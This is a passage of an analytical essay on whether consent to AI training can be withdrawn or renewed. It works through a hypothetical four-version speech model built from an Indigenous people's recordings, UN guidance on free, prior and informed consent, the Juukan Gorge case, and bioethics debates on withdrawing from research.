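# Withdrawal of consent and dynamic consent for continually changing AI systems

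## Why is one approval not enough for an AI system?

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is a people's collective agreement to a measure or project, given without coercion, before approval and with adequate information. It developed around projects on land, such as mines and dams. Under article 32 of the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a General Assembly resolution (United Nations, 2007), states must consult a people to obtain its consent before approving any project that affects its lands or other resources. Individual consent, in which one person permits a procedure or a use of personal data, developed separately in medicine and data protection law.

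A developer can retrain an AI system, give it a new purpose or sell it long after people have consented. What the system learned from a set of recordings also isn't stored in one place where someone could delete it. Two responses to these problems are withdrawal, which ends a consent already given, and dynamic consent, which keeps consent open through continuing communication and an interface where participants can see and change their choices.

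### Four words and a start date

The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues' *International Workshop on Methodologies regarding Free, Prior and Informed Consent* (2005) defined the phrase's four terms, and later UN texts draw on its definitions. "Free" rules out coercion, intimidation and manipulation. "Prior" means that the state or company asks well before it authorises or starts anything, and allows time for the Indigenous people's own way of deciding. "Informed" means that the people are told the project's size, pace, scope, reversibility, purpose and duration, the places affected, the likely impacts and risks, and the personnel and procedures involved. "Consent" comes from good-faith dialogue with representatives the people have chosen, and the people may refuse. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) calls for seeking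 consent at the design stage, before others have settled the crucial details, and rejects the idea of consent as a "yes" to a predetermined decision.

A dam fits these requirements fairly well. Engineers can draw the wall and map the valley it will flood. Construction has a definite start, and a refusal before then can prevent the flooding. The dam may later leak or silt up, but it will still be a dam. UN texts also call for ongoing consent, with review and renewal, but the phases they describe are those of a single project, from planning to closure.

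The vocabulary of consent is already used beyond land. IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, applies it to outsiders' access to traditional knowledge and asks them to state the purpose, duration and scope of that access. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft from the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, counts language among Indigenous data and includes the use of data by generative AI (systems that produce text, sound or images) in data governance. Questions of consent therefore clearly extend to a people's recordings of its language. The hard part is the scope of consent, meaning the uses, users, purposes and period it covers. A page of text can fix all of these for a researcher's visit to an archive, but with an AI model each of them can change while the consent form stays the same.

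### A speech model in four versions

In a hypothetical case, a people licenses 1,000 hours of recorded speech from 200 speakers to a developer. Version 1 is a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text and makes the people's sound archive searchable. The developer later retrains it for the same purpose (version 2), then fine-tunes it to generate voices (version 3). The developer sells version 4 to a new operator.

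A speech recognition model consists largely of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour. During training, the computer repeatedly runs recordings through the model, compares the output with the correct transcripts and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each hour of speech slightly changes a great many weights, but the finished model does not contain the recordings as files.

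| Version | Weights | Purpose | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First set, from the 1,000 hours | Transcribing the archive | The developer |
| 2 | New set, after retraining | Transcribing the archive | The developer |
| 3 | Version 2's weights, altered by fine-tuning | Generating voices | The developer |
| 4 | Same as version 3 | The buyer's choice | The buyer |

Retraining on new data changes a model's weights but not its purpose or operator. It also changes the model's errors, so version 2 might transcribe young speakers better and elders worse. The people's agreement covers version 2 if it names "a recogniser for the archive", but not if it names the particular model that the people tested.

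Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on less data and for a narrower purpose. Because it starts from the old weights, the model keeps much of what it learned from the first recordings, though its abilities may change completely. To get from version 2 to version 3, the developer would also have to add a component that produces sound. Speakers who agreed to help build a system that transcribes their language have now also helped build one that produces speech.

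A developer can copy a model into other models without changing the original, so the speakers may never notice. The developer can use the model's weights as the starting point for another model or merge them with a second set. The developer can also train a new model on text or audio the original generates, without transferring the recordings or the weights. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, point out that nobody can then trace the people whose work made the synthetic data possible.

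A provider can change a deployed AI service without changing the model's weights, for example by rewriting its standing instructions, loosening a filter, or connecting the model to a new store of documents that it searches before answering. *Adaptive Consent in Crisis AI* (Javed, Mussiraliyeva and colleagues, 2026) lists logs and search indexes, as well as training sets, among the places where a person's data can end up. Consent tied to a model's version number would not account for these changes or for the data held in logs and indexes.

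When an AI system gets a new operator, its weights and abilities can stay exactly the same, but a different party decides on the next use, holds the logs and answers complaints. The buyer of version 4 may have made no promise to the people who gave approval, and the developer's promises bind the buyer only if the contract of sale or the law requires it.

An AI system can be used for a new purpose without any technical change. The recogniser from version 1 could transcribe tapped telephone calls as readily as folk tales. Javed and colleagues describe a more gradual change in emergency services, where an organisation collects a caller's details to send help and later reuses them for retraining, for recovery planning or with new partners. Some laws address changes of purpose. In India, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), any new purpose, including model training,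 needs fresh consent unless a statutory exception applies. Re-consent means asking a party again because something has changed since it agreed. A trigger is a change or date that makes re-consent necessary under a rule set in advance.

### Consent to what, and whose

The consenting party is the person or people whose consent someone seeks. They may be a source of data for a system, or the system may operate on or around them. In July 2026, the chair of a United Nations panel on Indigenous peoples and AI listed both the taking of peoples' data without consent and the use of AI-enabled systems. In the speech case, the 200 speakers are sources. A villager who never recorded a word may still have a meeting transcribed by version 1, or get a telephone call in which version 3 imitates a cousin. Many people are in both positions. Kondrup's *Informed Consent, Redefined* describes patients whose records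 train medical models while other models influence their treatment, often without the patients' knowledge.

The difference between approving the use of a system and approving the use of data matters most when someone wants to withdraw consent. An operator can stop using a speech recogniser in one village by switching off the service there, without changing the model's weights. Ending the use of a speaker's data is harder because part of that use already happened when the model was trained.

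Individual and collective consent are also distinct. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent belongs to an identifiable person, who can withdraw it at any time. Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) belongs to a people, and the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples holds that individual members cannot exercise it. Consent forms signed by two hundred members therefore do not amount to the people's consent. Approval from the people's council, in turn, does not replace the consent of a speaker whose voice would be used in an AI system. She can refuse the use of her voice, but she may not have the right to license the story she recites. Hutiri and colleagues make a similar point about folk songs, which often have no traceable author and which communities may not regard as anyone's individual property. Data protection law makes little provision for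 such cases. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) gives the example of a group chat, where the messages concern everyone in it but legal consent attaches to one person at a time.

### Can consent to training be withdrawn?

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), who work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that people can agree to the first use of their data in training but cannot meaningfully agree to everything a model may later produce from it. They trace this "consent gap" partly to an "autonomy trap", in which consenting today helps build systems that later narrow a person's choices. The other two sources, a scope problem and a temporality problem, are directly relevant to systems that change.

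Pistilli and Trevelin's scope problem covers two situations that are better kept separate. In the first, nobody asks for consent. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites to build a face-recognition tool for the police, without telling the people pictured. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *Panel Discussion on rights of Indigenous Peoples and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the same complaint about languages, oral histories and faces. Because nobody consented, these cases reveal little about the limits of consent. In the second situation, a person agrees but cannot foresee the results. For example, a voice actor records for audiobooks, and the model could later make the same voice preach hatred, endorse a candidate or give financial advice. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that informed consent becomes impossible.

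That seems too strong. The actor agreed to a purpose, which did not require her to foresee every sentence of every audiobook. A political endorsement is outside that purpose whether or not she imagined one. But she has no way to make sure the model is used only for that purpose. Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, describe consent to training as a yes-or-no choice that gives no direct control over how, where or for how long others use the model. They propose a further check each time a user requests an output, in which the system compares the request with the rights holder's conditions. This could work while the developer runs the model on its own servers, but the buyer of version 4 has the weights and could remove the check.

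The temporality problem has three parts. Data persist, because their influence stays in the model's weights after a person changes her mind. Models evolve, and each round of training or fine-tuning takes the use of her data further from what she agreed to. Outputs multiply as generated material spreads and becomes training data for other models. Pistilli and Trevelin infer that consent to training cannot be meaningfully withdrawn. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* similarly concludes that opting out after training is pointless, because the model may keep outputting the personal data it learned.

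Persistence is partly technical. If one of the 200 speakers withdraws, the developer can delete her five hours of speech from the dataset in a minute, but the model's weights stay the same. Nobody can pick out the weights that hold her voice, because all the speakers shaped the same ones. The sure remedy is to retrain without her data, although machine unlearning methods aim to remove the influence of chosen data more cheaply. Retraining costs far more for a general-purpose model trained on much of the public internet than for a model trained on a thousand hours of speech. In 2024 the French data protection authority recommended that providers who still hold their training data retrain periodically to honour erasure requests, where this is not disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is practical, especially for open models with no business behind them, and add that even a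 retrained model may show residual effects of the old data. This can happen if the new run starts from the old weights or uses material the old model generated, but not if the model is trained from scratch on data that contains neither the withdrawn data nor the old model's output.

Mixing everyone's data in the same weights is a design choice. *FlexOlmo* (2025) presents a language model made of separate parts, or "experts", each trained on one owner's data without the owner having to share it. A routing mechanism joins the parts afterwards. Whoever runs the model can leave an expert out without further training, so an owner's contribution can be withdrawn as a whole. Adding the owners' experts to one trained on public data improved results by 41% on average, and the combined model outperformed a standard model of the same type built with the same amount of computation and no restrictions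 on data. In the speech case, this design would let the people take out its 1,000 hours together, but withdrawing a single speaker's five hours would be about as hard as before, because they would remain blended with those of the other 199.

Other obstacles come from record-keeping and contracts. Pistilli and Trevelin note that companies deploying a model often lack the datasets behind it, so they cannot find the people they would need to ask again. This is a real barrier today, but a developer can remove much of it by keeping a register of speakers and requiring deploying companies to consult it. Evolution is also a decision, since somebody chose to build version 3 on version 2. Multiplication is the hardest to address because no architecture can recall a synthetic voice that strangers have saved, or a model that a third party has trained on it. The developer's choice comes earlier, when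 deciding whether to release the weights and the voices at all.

Pistilli and Trevelin contrast AI with a medical procedure, which has a beginning and an end. A patient cannot withdraw consent to an operation that is over, and withdrawal does not by itself drain a flooded valley, which is one reason a people should know beforehand whether a project can be reversed. Consent to an AI system, however, continues to authorise new acts, such as the next transcription, the next round of training or the sale. Withdrawal can prevent those acts. Javed and colleagues distinguish what an operator can do at once, which is to bar a record from future training and searches, from what takes longer, such as rebuilding indexes and retraining. Their design is for crisis services and has not been deployed, but the distinction applies to any system that keeps changing. Withdrawal that prevents version 3 is useful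 even if the weights of version 1 remain unchanged.

The effect of withdrawing consent then depends largely on when a person withdraws. While only version 1 exists, one developer has the recordings, the weights and the list of speakers, and can delete what it holds or retrain the model. After the sale, the buyer has weights that can reproduce the voices of the 200 speakers, but perhaps neither their recordings nor their names.

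## Does free, prior and informed consent end once it is given?

Neither the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples nor the main treaties behind it contain a rule on withdrawing consent. Most guidance from UN bodies, aid agencies and lenders treats consent as continuing after a people has said yes, but these organizations differ on what it takes to end it.

### What the Declaration leaves open

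Article 32 of the Declaration calls for "free and informed consent prior to the approval of any project". For the period after approval, it provides for redress and for measures to limit harm, but not for seeking consent again.

Five other articles refer to FPIC, in connection with relocation, cultural property, new laws, lands that others have taken or damaged, and hazardous materials. Article 11, on cultural property, comes closest to the problem of recorded speech and stories. It entitles a people to redress, which may include getting the property back, when others have taken its cultural or intellectual property without consent. No article deals with a people that agreed and later changed its mind.

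The gap allows two readings. The first is that consent applies only at the moment of approval, and afterwards the people relies on whatever its agreement with the state or company provides. Article 37, which requires states to honour their agreements with Indigenous peoples, fits this reading. The second is that the right to consent comes from self-determination, which is a continuing right, so giving approval once does not end it.

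The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a panel of independent experts that advises the Human Rights Council, took the second view in its 2018 study. It wrote that the Declaration "does not envision a single moment or action" but a dialogue running from planning through implementation to follow-up. It based this partly on the phrase "consult and cooperate" in the Declaration, which it interpreted as giving a people the right to influence the outcome. That is a fair reading of "cooperate". But a right to continuing dialogue is weaker than a power to stop a project, because a company can meet with a people's council every month and still continue mining.

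The Declaration is also a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty. The stronger legal support for consent comes from treaties whose texts never mention FPIC. The UN-REDD Programme (2013), a UN initiative on deforestation, collected much of this material in a legal guide. For example, in *Poma Poma v. Peru* (2009), an Aymara herder complained to the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, that state wells had dried out her community's pastures. The Committee held that where a measure substantially interferes with a community's culturally significant economic activities, participation requires "not mere consultation but the free, prior and informed consent" of its members.

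The Covenant binds the states that have ratified it. The committee's interpretation carries authority, but governments do not always accept that they must follow it. The committee's other comments in the guide, from Canada in 2006 to Kenya in 2012, concern whether governments sought consent. None of them concerns a people that gave consent and wanted to withdraw it.

Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization requires states that have ratified it to consult Indigenous peoples with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. The Expert Mechanism considers that the Declaration goes further. The Nagoya Protocol covers access to genetic resources, such as medicinal plants, and to traditional knowledge about them. States that require consent for access to genetic resources must make rules for written terms, which may cover later use by third parties and changes of intent. The protocol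 doesn't apply to recordings of a language as such. If it did, the sale to a new operator in the speech model example would be a third-party use, and the move from transcribing to generating voices would be a change of intent.

### Consent in phases

The Expert Mechanism's 2018 study says that a people must have the chance to consent to each relevant aspect of a project. A general statement of consent is not enough if, for example, it does not acknowledge the different phases of development or the project's entire scope or impact. Consent must also be "ongoing", with "express opportunities and requirements for review and renewal set by the parties". The study recommends that agreements state the project's duration and likely impacts, and include a timetable with opportunities to negotiate continuing terms and licences. The people should take part in monitoring, and there should be a way to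 bring disputes, including before a court.

In mining, the phases might be exploration, construction, extraction and closure. An agreement on the speech model could list the recogniser, each later round of retraining, the voice generator and any transfer to a new operator. By this standard, a people that signed a one-line agreement to "the development of language technology" would not have consented to the voice generator, because nobody asked for its consent to that phase.

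Review and renewal protect a community differently from a right to withdraw. If permission has to be renewed every three years, it lapses if nobody acts, so the operator has to come back and ask. This helps a small community with little time to follow a developer's release notes. Under a right to withdraw, permission continues until the community notices a problem, reaches a decision and gives notice, but the community can end it between renewal dates.

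But the words "set by the parties" leave much to negotiation. A company may offer only one review in twenty years. The study doesn't settle whether a people can stop a project between reviews if the agreement doesn't cover this.

The study mentions revocation once, when it quotes a guide for businesses by the UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility initiative. According to the guide, Indigenous peoples "in some circumstances, may revoke their consent previously given". The study doesn't define the circumstances. It then discusses Canadian mining, where First Nations signed agreements on 198 projects between 1975 and 2015. Some of those agreements covered projects that the First Nations did not want but believed they could not refuse.

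The Canadian example raises the question of whether consent was valid in the first place, while withdrawal matters for consent that was valid when given. If a people signed because it saw no way to refuse, its consent was not free, and it can argue that it never validly consented. A people can make the same argument if its representatives had no mandate or if a developer misled it about what a model could do.

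### The dispute over "veto"

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the Declaration in 2007. One of their objections was that FPIC would give Indigenous peoples a veto. All four later endorsed the Declaration, but the word "veto" is still used in debates about FPIC.

The Expert Mechanism thinks that arguing over whether peoples have a "veto" largely detracts from FPIC and undermines the concept's legitimacy. It prefers to describe what a refusal does. A people may refuse because the proposal is against its interests, and the Expert Mechanism expects such a refusal to convince the other side not to risk proceeding. A people may also withhold consent temporarily because the process was faulty, propose an alternative, or refuse because it has good reason to distrust the whole consultation.

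A state that proceeds anyway enters what the study calls a "legal grey area" and may have to defend itself in court, where it must prove that its decision meets strict conditions, including necessity and proportionality. The study quotes James Anaya, a former UN special rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, who held that private gain or state revenue alone is not a valid public objective. A state can therefore sometimes override a refusal, but this is meant to be exceptional.

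Figures from Colombia suggest that refusal is often a stage in bargaining. Colombia held about 156 consultations between 1991 and 2012. According to the study, Indigenous peoples opposed 30%, yet 95% of projects reached a favourable outcome. The two percentages come from different submissions, so they may not cover the same cases, and it is unclear from the study for whom the outcomes were favourable. Still, the figures don't fit the claim that Indigenous peoples routinely block development.

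The Expert Mechanism avoids the word "veto", and so also avoids saying how strong a later withdrawal would be. A withdrawal would presumably have the same effect as a refusal at the start, so the state would have to show that continuing the project was necessary and proportionate. By then, however, the company will have spent money and hired people, and it will argue that this should count in its favour.

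### Three positions on changing one's mind

Practical guidance is more direct. The Food and Agriculture Organization, a UN agency, wrote *Free Prior and Informed Consent* (2016), a manual for project managers, with six aid and development organisations. *What is Free, Prior and Informed Consent (FPIC)?* (2022) is an explainer from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a civil society organisation. Earlier draft guidelines from the UN-REDD Programme (2010) list "the option to reconsider" as part of what consent means.

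The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's lender to private companies, makes consent a condition of finance for some projects. Its loan contracts bind borrowers to its standard, though the standard itself isn't law. National laws add their own rules. Together, these texts contain three positions.

| Position | Where it appears | Wording or rule | What the people needs to show |
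|---|---|---|---|
| A people may withdraw at any time | FAO, IHRB | "they can withdraw it at any stage" | Nothing |
| A people may reconsider after a change | UN-REDD Programme, FAO, IHRB | "the option to reconsider" | A changed activity or relevant new information |
| Consent binds while the agreed conditions hold | IFC guidance, Peru's consultation law, FAO on written agreements | "binding and enforceable" (FAO) | A broken condition or an expired term |

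The first position has less independent support than the table suggests. The FAO manual and the IHRB explainer contain the same sentence, word for word, about withdrawal "at any stage", so they hardly count as separate authorities. Neither cites a treaty or a court decision for it.

Both texts also contain the second position, which doesn't obviously fit with the first. If a people can withdraw at any stage for any reason, they don't need a separate option to reconsider when the project changes. One way to reconcile the two positions is to treat this option as the company's duty to seek consent again (re-consent) whenever its plans change, while the people remain free to withdraw on their own initiative at other times. That would be a sensible system, but the FAO manual doesn't explicitly describe it. IHRB's wording makes this reading harder to defend, because a later passage allows consent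 to be "withdrawn or reconsidered at any time if the proposed activities change" or new information emerges, which seems to make withdrawal itself depend on a change.

The third position is the most familiar in contract law. IFC guidance to borrowers says that an agreement should remain valid for the whole life of the project, although the company should adapt its plans if circumstances change. Peru's 2011 consultation law makes an agreement between the state and an Indigenous people binding on both, but the state decides if they reach no agreement.

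The Philippines has a strong national rule requiring consent, but the rule leaves open whether a people can later withdraw valid consent. Under the Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997, government agencies may not license a project on ancestral land without the people's consent. A people may also stop or suspend a project that has not satisfied the consultation process. This power can halt work that has already begun, but it is a remedy for defective consent. A people that went through a proper process and later regretted the result would have to look for a remedy in its written agreement.

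The FAO manual comes closest to combining the three positions. It recommends a written document affirming that its decisions are binding and enforceable, and it lists "Terms for withdrawal of consent" among the agreement's contents. The people is therefore bound by the agreement but can withdraw under its terms. The list doesn't prescribe those terms. They could allow withdrawal at a month's notice, followed by a wind-down (an agreed, time-limited way of ending the use), or be so narrow that no people could ever meet them.

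Other parts of the manual help make withdrawal effective in practice. The parties should agree on independent verification and a complaints procedure, and choose a mediator before any dispute arises. A specific clause should halt operations in the project area during a dispute. The manual treats a severe breakdown in relations, which might end in withdrawal, as a reason to suspend the project. Possible remedies include returning land and "intangible resources", restoring damaged ecosystems, and payment.

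It then matters who decides whether the conditions for reconsidering exist. A developer may call the step from transcription to voice generation an upgrade, while the speakers' people calls it a new project. In 2018, the Expert Mechanism addressed the similar question of who determines whether a project affects a people at all. It started from the people's own perspective, because a people may see harms that the state or the company has missed. The same approach would suit disputes over change, with an independent mediator if the two sides still disagree.

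### New information at Juukan Gorge

New facts can emerge after a people has given consent, as happened in Western Australia. In 2011 the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people (PKKP) signed an agreement that allowed the mining company Rio Tinto to mine on their land. In 2013 a state minister gave the company permission to damage two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge. In 2014 archaeologists excavated the site and found that people had used one of the shelters for about 46,000 years. They also found a plaited belt of human hair, about 4,000 years old, with a genetic link to living PKKP people.

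This new information was highly relevant, but the state's heritage law had no procedure for reopening the minister's permission. In May 2020 the PKKP learned that a blast was imminent and tried to stop it. Rio Tinto said it could not safely remove the explosives it had already laid, and it destroyed the shelters. After a public outcry and a parliamentary inquiry, the company's chief executive and two other senior managers left. In 2025 Rio Tinto and the PKKP signed a new agreement on managing the land together.

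The PKKP were able to reopen the relationship only after the loss. They had an agreement and a legitimate reason to reconsider, and the company later admitted it had been wrong, but no clause or law required work to stop while they reconsidered. The FAO manual's halting clause addresses this problem, provided that it takes effect before anyone lays the explosive charges.

Refusal before work begins is easier to enforce, as a case in the FAO manual illustrates. In 2013 the Supreme Court of India affirmed that village councils in the Niyamgiri hills had the authority to give or withhold consent to a bauxite mine that the company Vedanta planned there. The court barred the mine's backers from going near the meetings. Twelve councils met over more than a month, and all of them refused. Because the forest was still standing, they didn't have to seek a remedy for damage or argue about money already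 spent on digging.

### What the UN has said about data and AI

The Expert Mechanism published a draft study on Indigenous peoples' right to data in May 2025, and the final version, a UN Human Rights Council document, followed in August. In both, the Expert Mechanism calls for FPIC to be part of data governance, which it says includes both the collection and reuse of data, and both individual and collective consent. Both versions also extend Indigenous sovereignty from data to what developers build with them, including algorithmic models and AI systems.

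If a people has authority over the recogniser as well as its recordings, it has a basis for objecting to the next round of training or to a sale. Otherwise, it could ask for its recordings back but would have no say over the recogniser. The Expert Mechanism's advice isn't law, though, and few developers have accepted a claim to authority over a model in a contract.

The two versions differ in ways that bear on consent. The final version omits a sentence in the draft that called for strict regulations requiring AI systems to recognise and accommodate Indigenous data. But it has a stronger passage on repatriation, the return of data to the people they came from. The draft only listed repatriation among the subjects of data governance. In the final version, the Expert Mechanism advises states, companies, museums, archives and universities to return Indigenous data they acquired in the past.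 It also describes regaining control over data that others collected without consent as a way of repairing historical injustice.

Repatriation would help a people whose recordings have sat in a foreign university for sixty years, but it differs from withdrawal. An archive can return the tapes and keep a digital copy, and a developer can return its copy and keep the model trained on it. Repatriation also applies to data that a people never agreed to share, whereas withdrawal requires earlier consent.

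Neither version of the study contains a procedure for withdrawing consent. Many of the examples concern data collection, such as the FPIC processes in Colombia's 2018 census and Brazil's more recent one. Namibia goes somewhat further by consulting Indigenous peoples about who will own the data and how others might use it in future, which is part of defining the scope of consent. The study also recommends documenting consultations, with the parties' agreement, so that people can later monitor whether everyone keeps to the terms. A people that wants to withdraw from the speech project because the developer exceeded its permission will need that record.

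The study is less helpful to peoples affected by AI systems than to peoples whose data go into them. It mentions New Zealand supermarkets that introduced facial recognition, which then misidentified Māori shoppers. Māori may never have given any consent that they could withdraw. The draft defined Indigenous data broadly, including information that "may affect" Indigenous peoples, and this could make such systems subject to collective consent. But the 2018 study's main test for whether a project needs FPIC is whether it is likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's life, land or resources. Facial recognition in a supermarket might meet that test if it led to repeated false accusations, but the test was not designed for such systems.

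The IFC's standard on Indigenous peoples might also require consent. According to the Expert Mechanism, it does so for projects that use a people's cultural heritage, including knowledge and practices, for commercial purposes, among others. Training a voice model on recited stories and selling the model would seem to fit this description. But the standard would apply only if the IFC financed the company, and an AI start-up is more likely to get its money from venture capital.

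Broader UN statements on AI refer to the whole life of a system. *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples’ rights in the age of AI*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), cites a 2024 General Assembly resolution on respecting human rights "throughout the life cycle" of AI systems. It also cites a 2025 recommendation by the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues to include Indigenous peoples in the development, governance and application of AI. In August of that year, the United Nations (2025) warned that AI without safeguards could lead to further appropriation of Indigenous culture and knowledge without consent. In October, a draft resolution before the UN Human Rights Council (2025) took note of the data study, which in diplomatic language stops short of endorsing it.

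The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus addressed the July 2026 panel on Indigenous peoples and AI, part of the Expert Mechanism's annual session in Geneva. A member of the governing council of the Sami Parliament in Norway also spoke there, according to the United Nations transcript.

The phrase "life cycle" resembles the Expert Mechanism's account of consent as a process that runs from planning to follow-up, and a right to withdraw would fit into it. But a general duty to respect rights at every stage doesn't specify whom a developer must ask before retraining a model, or how quickly the developer must act when a people tells it to stop.

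The older FAO manual would help the people in the speech example more. Their council could use the manual's list to write an agreement that treats the recogniser and the voice generator as separate phases, names who may give notice of withdrawal, and suspends new training during a dispute. Monitoring would be the hardest item to apply, because nobody in the village can see a developer fine-tune version 2 on a server abroad the way people living near a mine can see an excavator cross a boundary. A right to reconsider when the activity changes would help them little unless the developer also had to report each change and let an independent inspector check its training records.

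## Why should consent be revocable, and who may withdraw it for a group?

The FAO manual allows a people to withdraw its consent at any stage, but also recommends agreements that bind the people. Whether both can be right depends on what kind of act consent is. Someone can normally take back permission but not a promise, because other people may rely on the promise.

### Permission and promise

Tom Dougherty's encyclopedia entry *Consent* (2021) describes permission as a release from a duty. If Bethany tells her neighbour he may cut across her lawn on Friday, she releases him from his duty to keep off it. In Dougherty's earlier paper *Fickle consent* (2013), Bethany withdraws this permission on Thursday because she wrongly decides that the neighbour stole her garden gnome. He must then keep off the lawn, even though he can prove his innocence and knows she will later say she wouldn't have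 minded. By contrast, a man who promises to help a friend move house can't get out of it by announcing that he takes the promise back.

Dougherty, a philosopher, asks why people can revoke permission when they could have treated it as binding, like a promise. Respect for autonomy doesn't settle the matter, because Bethany's earlier decision was as much her own as the later one. Dougherty answers that people do best under a general rule that a present refusal overrides past consent, because they keep their options open and others make fewer mistakes about whether someone consents. The rule can be worth having even if it sometimes produces a silly result, as in the case of Bethany's lawn.

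A rule that rests on people's interests can have exceptions where those interests differ. Dougherty exempts binding contracts and notes that nearly all landlords must give tenants reasonable notice. A refusal also counts only if the person is in a suitable state of mind, and philosophers disagree about what that means. In one version of the Odysseus story, the Sirens' song changes what he wants but leaves him calm and sane. Dougherty thinks the sailors must then untie him, but a conference audience voted 27 to 10 that they could leave him tied to the mast.

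*Consent as an act of commitment* (Goodin, 2024) treats consent as a commitment to give someone permission, which blurs the line between permission and promise. A commitment can have an end date or an exit clause, so consent need not be permanent on this view. The view would also help explain why a person who lets others rely on her permission and then withdraws it without warning may treat them badly, even if she is entitled to withdraw it.

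In the agreement on the speech model, the speakers and their people permit recording and training, but the two sides may also make promises. The developer might promise the archive a free recogniser, and the people might promise to return part of an advance if they withdraw early. Withdrawing would end the permission, but the people might still owe that part of the advance.

### The right to leave a study

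Medical ethicists have examined withdrawal closely, because nearly every code of research ethics lets participants leave. Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014) point out in *The evolution of withdrawal* that the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials of Nazi doctors, let subjects end an experiment only if they reached a state in which continuing seemed impossible. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of principles, now allows withdrawal "at any time without reprisal". In 2011 the ethicist Søren Holm described the right to withdraw as "unconditional".

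Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, found little existing argument for the right to withdraw and gave five reasons for it. Researchers know more than participants about a trial's risks. Even a well-informed participant can't know beforehand how burdensome the trial will feel. Researchers can recruit extra people in case some leave, but a participant can't spread her risk over many trials. Procedures may invade the body, which society protects more strictly than property. Finally, a right to leave helps the public trust research.

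Schaefer and Wertheimer reject a simpler argument, that research, like sex, requires consent at every moment. A furniture maker agrees to deliver 500 beds to a hotel by 1 June or pay a penalty. By May he may be making beds only to avoid the penalty. If every contract required continuing consent, the hotel could never enforce this one. They instead defend a right to leave research without penalty. Researchers are already forbidden to physically force anyone to stay, and American courts don't ordinarily order people to perform a specific act, though they may award compensation.

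Other ethicists think the right to withdraw goes too far. Edwards (2005), in *Research Participation and the Right to Withdraw*, argues that competent adults who have consented should not necessarily have an absolute right to leave. Chwang (2008), in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, imagines a study in which participants take a safe but very expensive drug that raises blood oxygen levels, then wear a clip on one finger for five minutes. The researcher can't afford to lose any readings, so the study will run only if everyone guarantees to stay. Chwang thinks participants may give that guarantee, because being able to trade a right away is itself a freedom, as when someone gives up sleeping in on Saturdays to volunteer at a soup kitchen.

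Chwang's example, five minutes with a finger clip, is a very easy case. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, discusses a harder one. A woman who was going to swing into a canyon on a rope told her boyfriend earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump. At the edge she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway. She was later glad that he had, but Sun concludes that he wronged her. In Sun's view, people have no authority to deprive their future selves of the ability to protect their bodies.

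Sun also argues for a lower standard for withdrawing consent than for giving it. Acting on someone's body without her consent wrongs her, but holding back after she has consented usually doesn't, so a person in doubt should stop. Dougherty thinks a surgeon might carry on when a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic begs him to stop, because pain and fear have disturbed her judgment. Sun disagrees. The patient could not fully imagine the pain when she agreed, so Sun seems right unless stopping would endanger the patient.

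In *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, McConnell (2010) defends withdrawal as a right that participants can't give up. McConnell also mentions an interest in withdrawing that doesn't depend on the body. Someone who has completed a survey may come to object to the study on moral grounds and not want to be complicit in it.

*Withdrawal from Biobank Research* (Hug, Hermerén and Johansson, 2012) quotes Holm's suggestion that participants might have a duty not to leave without good reasons. Researchers could then ask participants to justify leaving, so the right to withdraw would no longer be unconditional. Hug and colleagues point out that ethics boards, especially in different countries, may disagree about which reasons are sufficient. The difficulty is greater for a people, because if a developer or a court could reject its reasons, it would lose much of the control that a right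 to withdraw should give it.

### When only the data remain

Once a speaker has made her recordings, the developer no longer needs her body. Schaefer and Wertheimer doubt that their five reasons entitle people to take back data or tissue samples. They argue that bodily integrity covers flesh and bone, not information about the body, and that people don't think of themselves as "strewn about the floor" after a haircut. Sun also limits the argument to the body and accepts that a gift of property can be irrevocable.

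Helgesson and Johnsson (2005), in *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples*, are more favourable to withdrawal. They found no explicit argument for it in the guidelines they studied, but considered the arguments against it inconclusive. They concluded that autonomy, privacy, personal integrity and trust in research give sufficient reason for a right to withdraw from research on samples, although participants should be able to waive that right in certain cases.

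Of these reasons, personal integrity fits the voice generator best. Someone can use a synthetic voice to interfere with the speaker as a person without touching her body, which isn't true of a searchable archive. For example, they can use it to ask her cousin for money. She then has to live among people who have heard things in her voice that she never said, and this can happen again whenever someone uses version 3.

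Privacy matters most if a system reveals who a speaker is or what she said about her family. Schaefer and Wertheimer accept that privacy, fear of discrimination or a claim to property might justify control over data, but they would treat such control as separate from the right to leave a study. So a speaker who stops attending recording sessions has not necessarily asked the developer to delete her earlier recordings.

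Autonomy is harder to apply. Hug and colleagues warn that giving a person more options does not necessarily promote her autonomy, and Dougherty's point that a person's past decisions are also her own applies here too. Autonomy supports withdrawal most clearly when the developer plans something the earlier decision did not cover.

Most of Schaefer and Wertheimer's reasons also apply to a model that keeps changing, perhaps more strongly than to stored blood samples.

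| Reason | In a drug trial | In the speech project, after recording |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily integrity | Procedures may invade the body | No longer applies |
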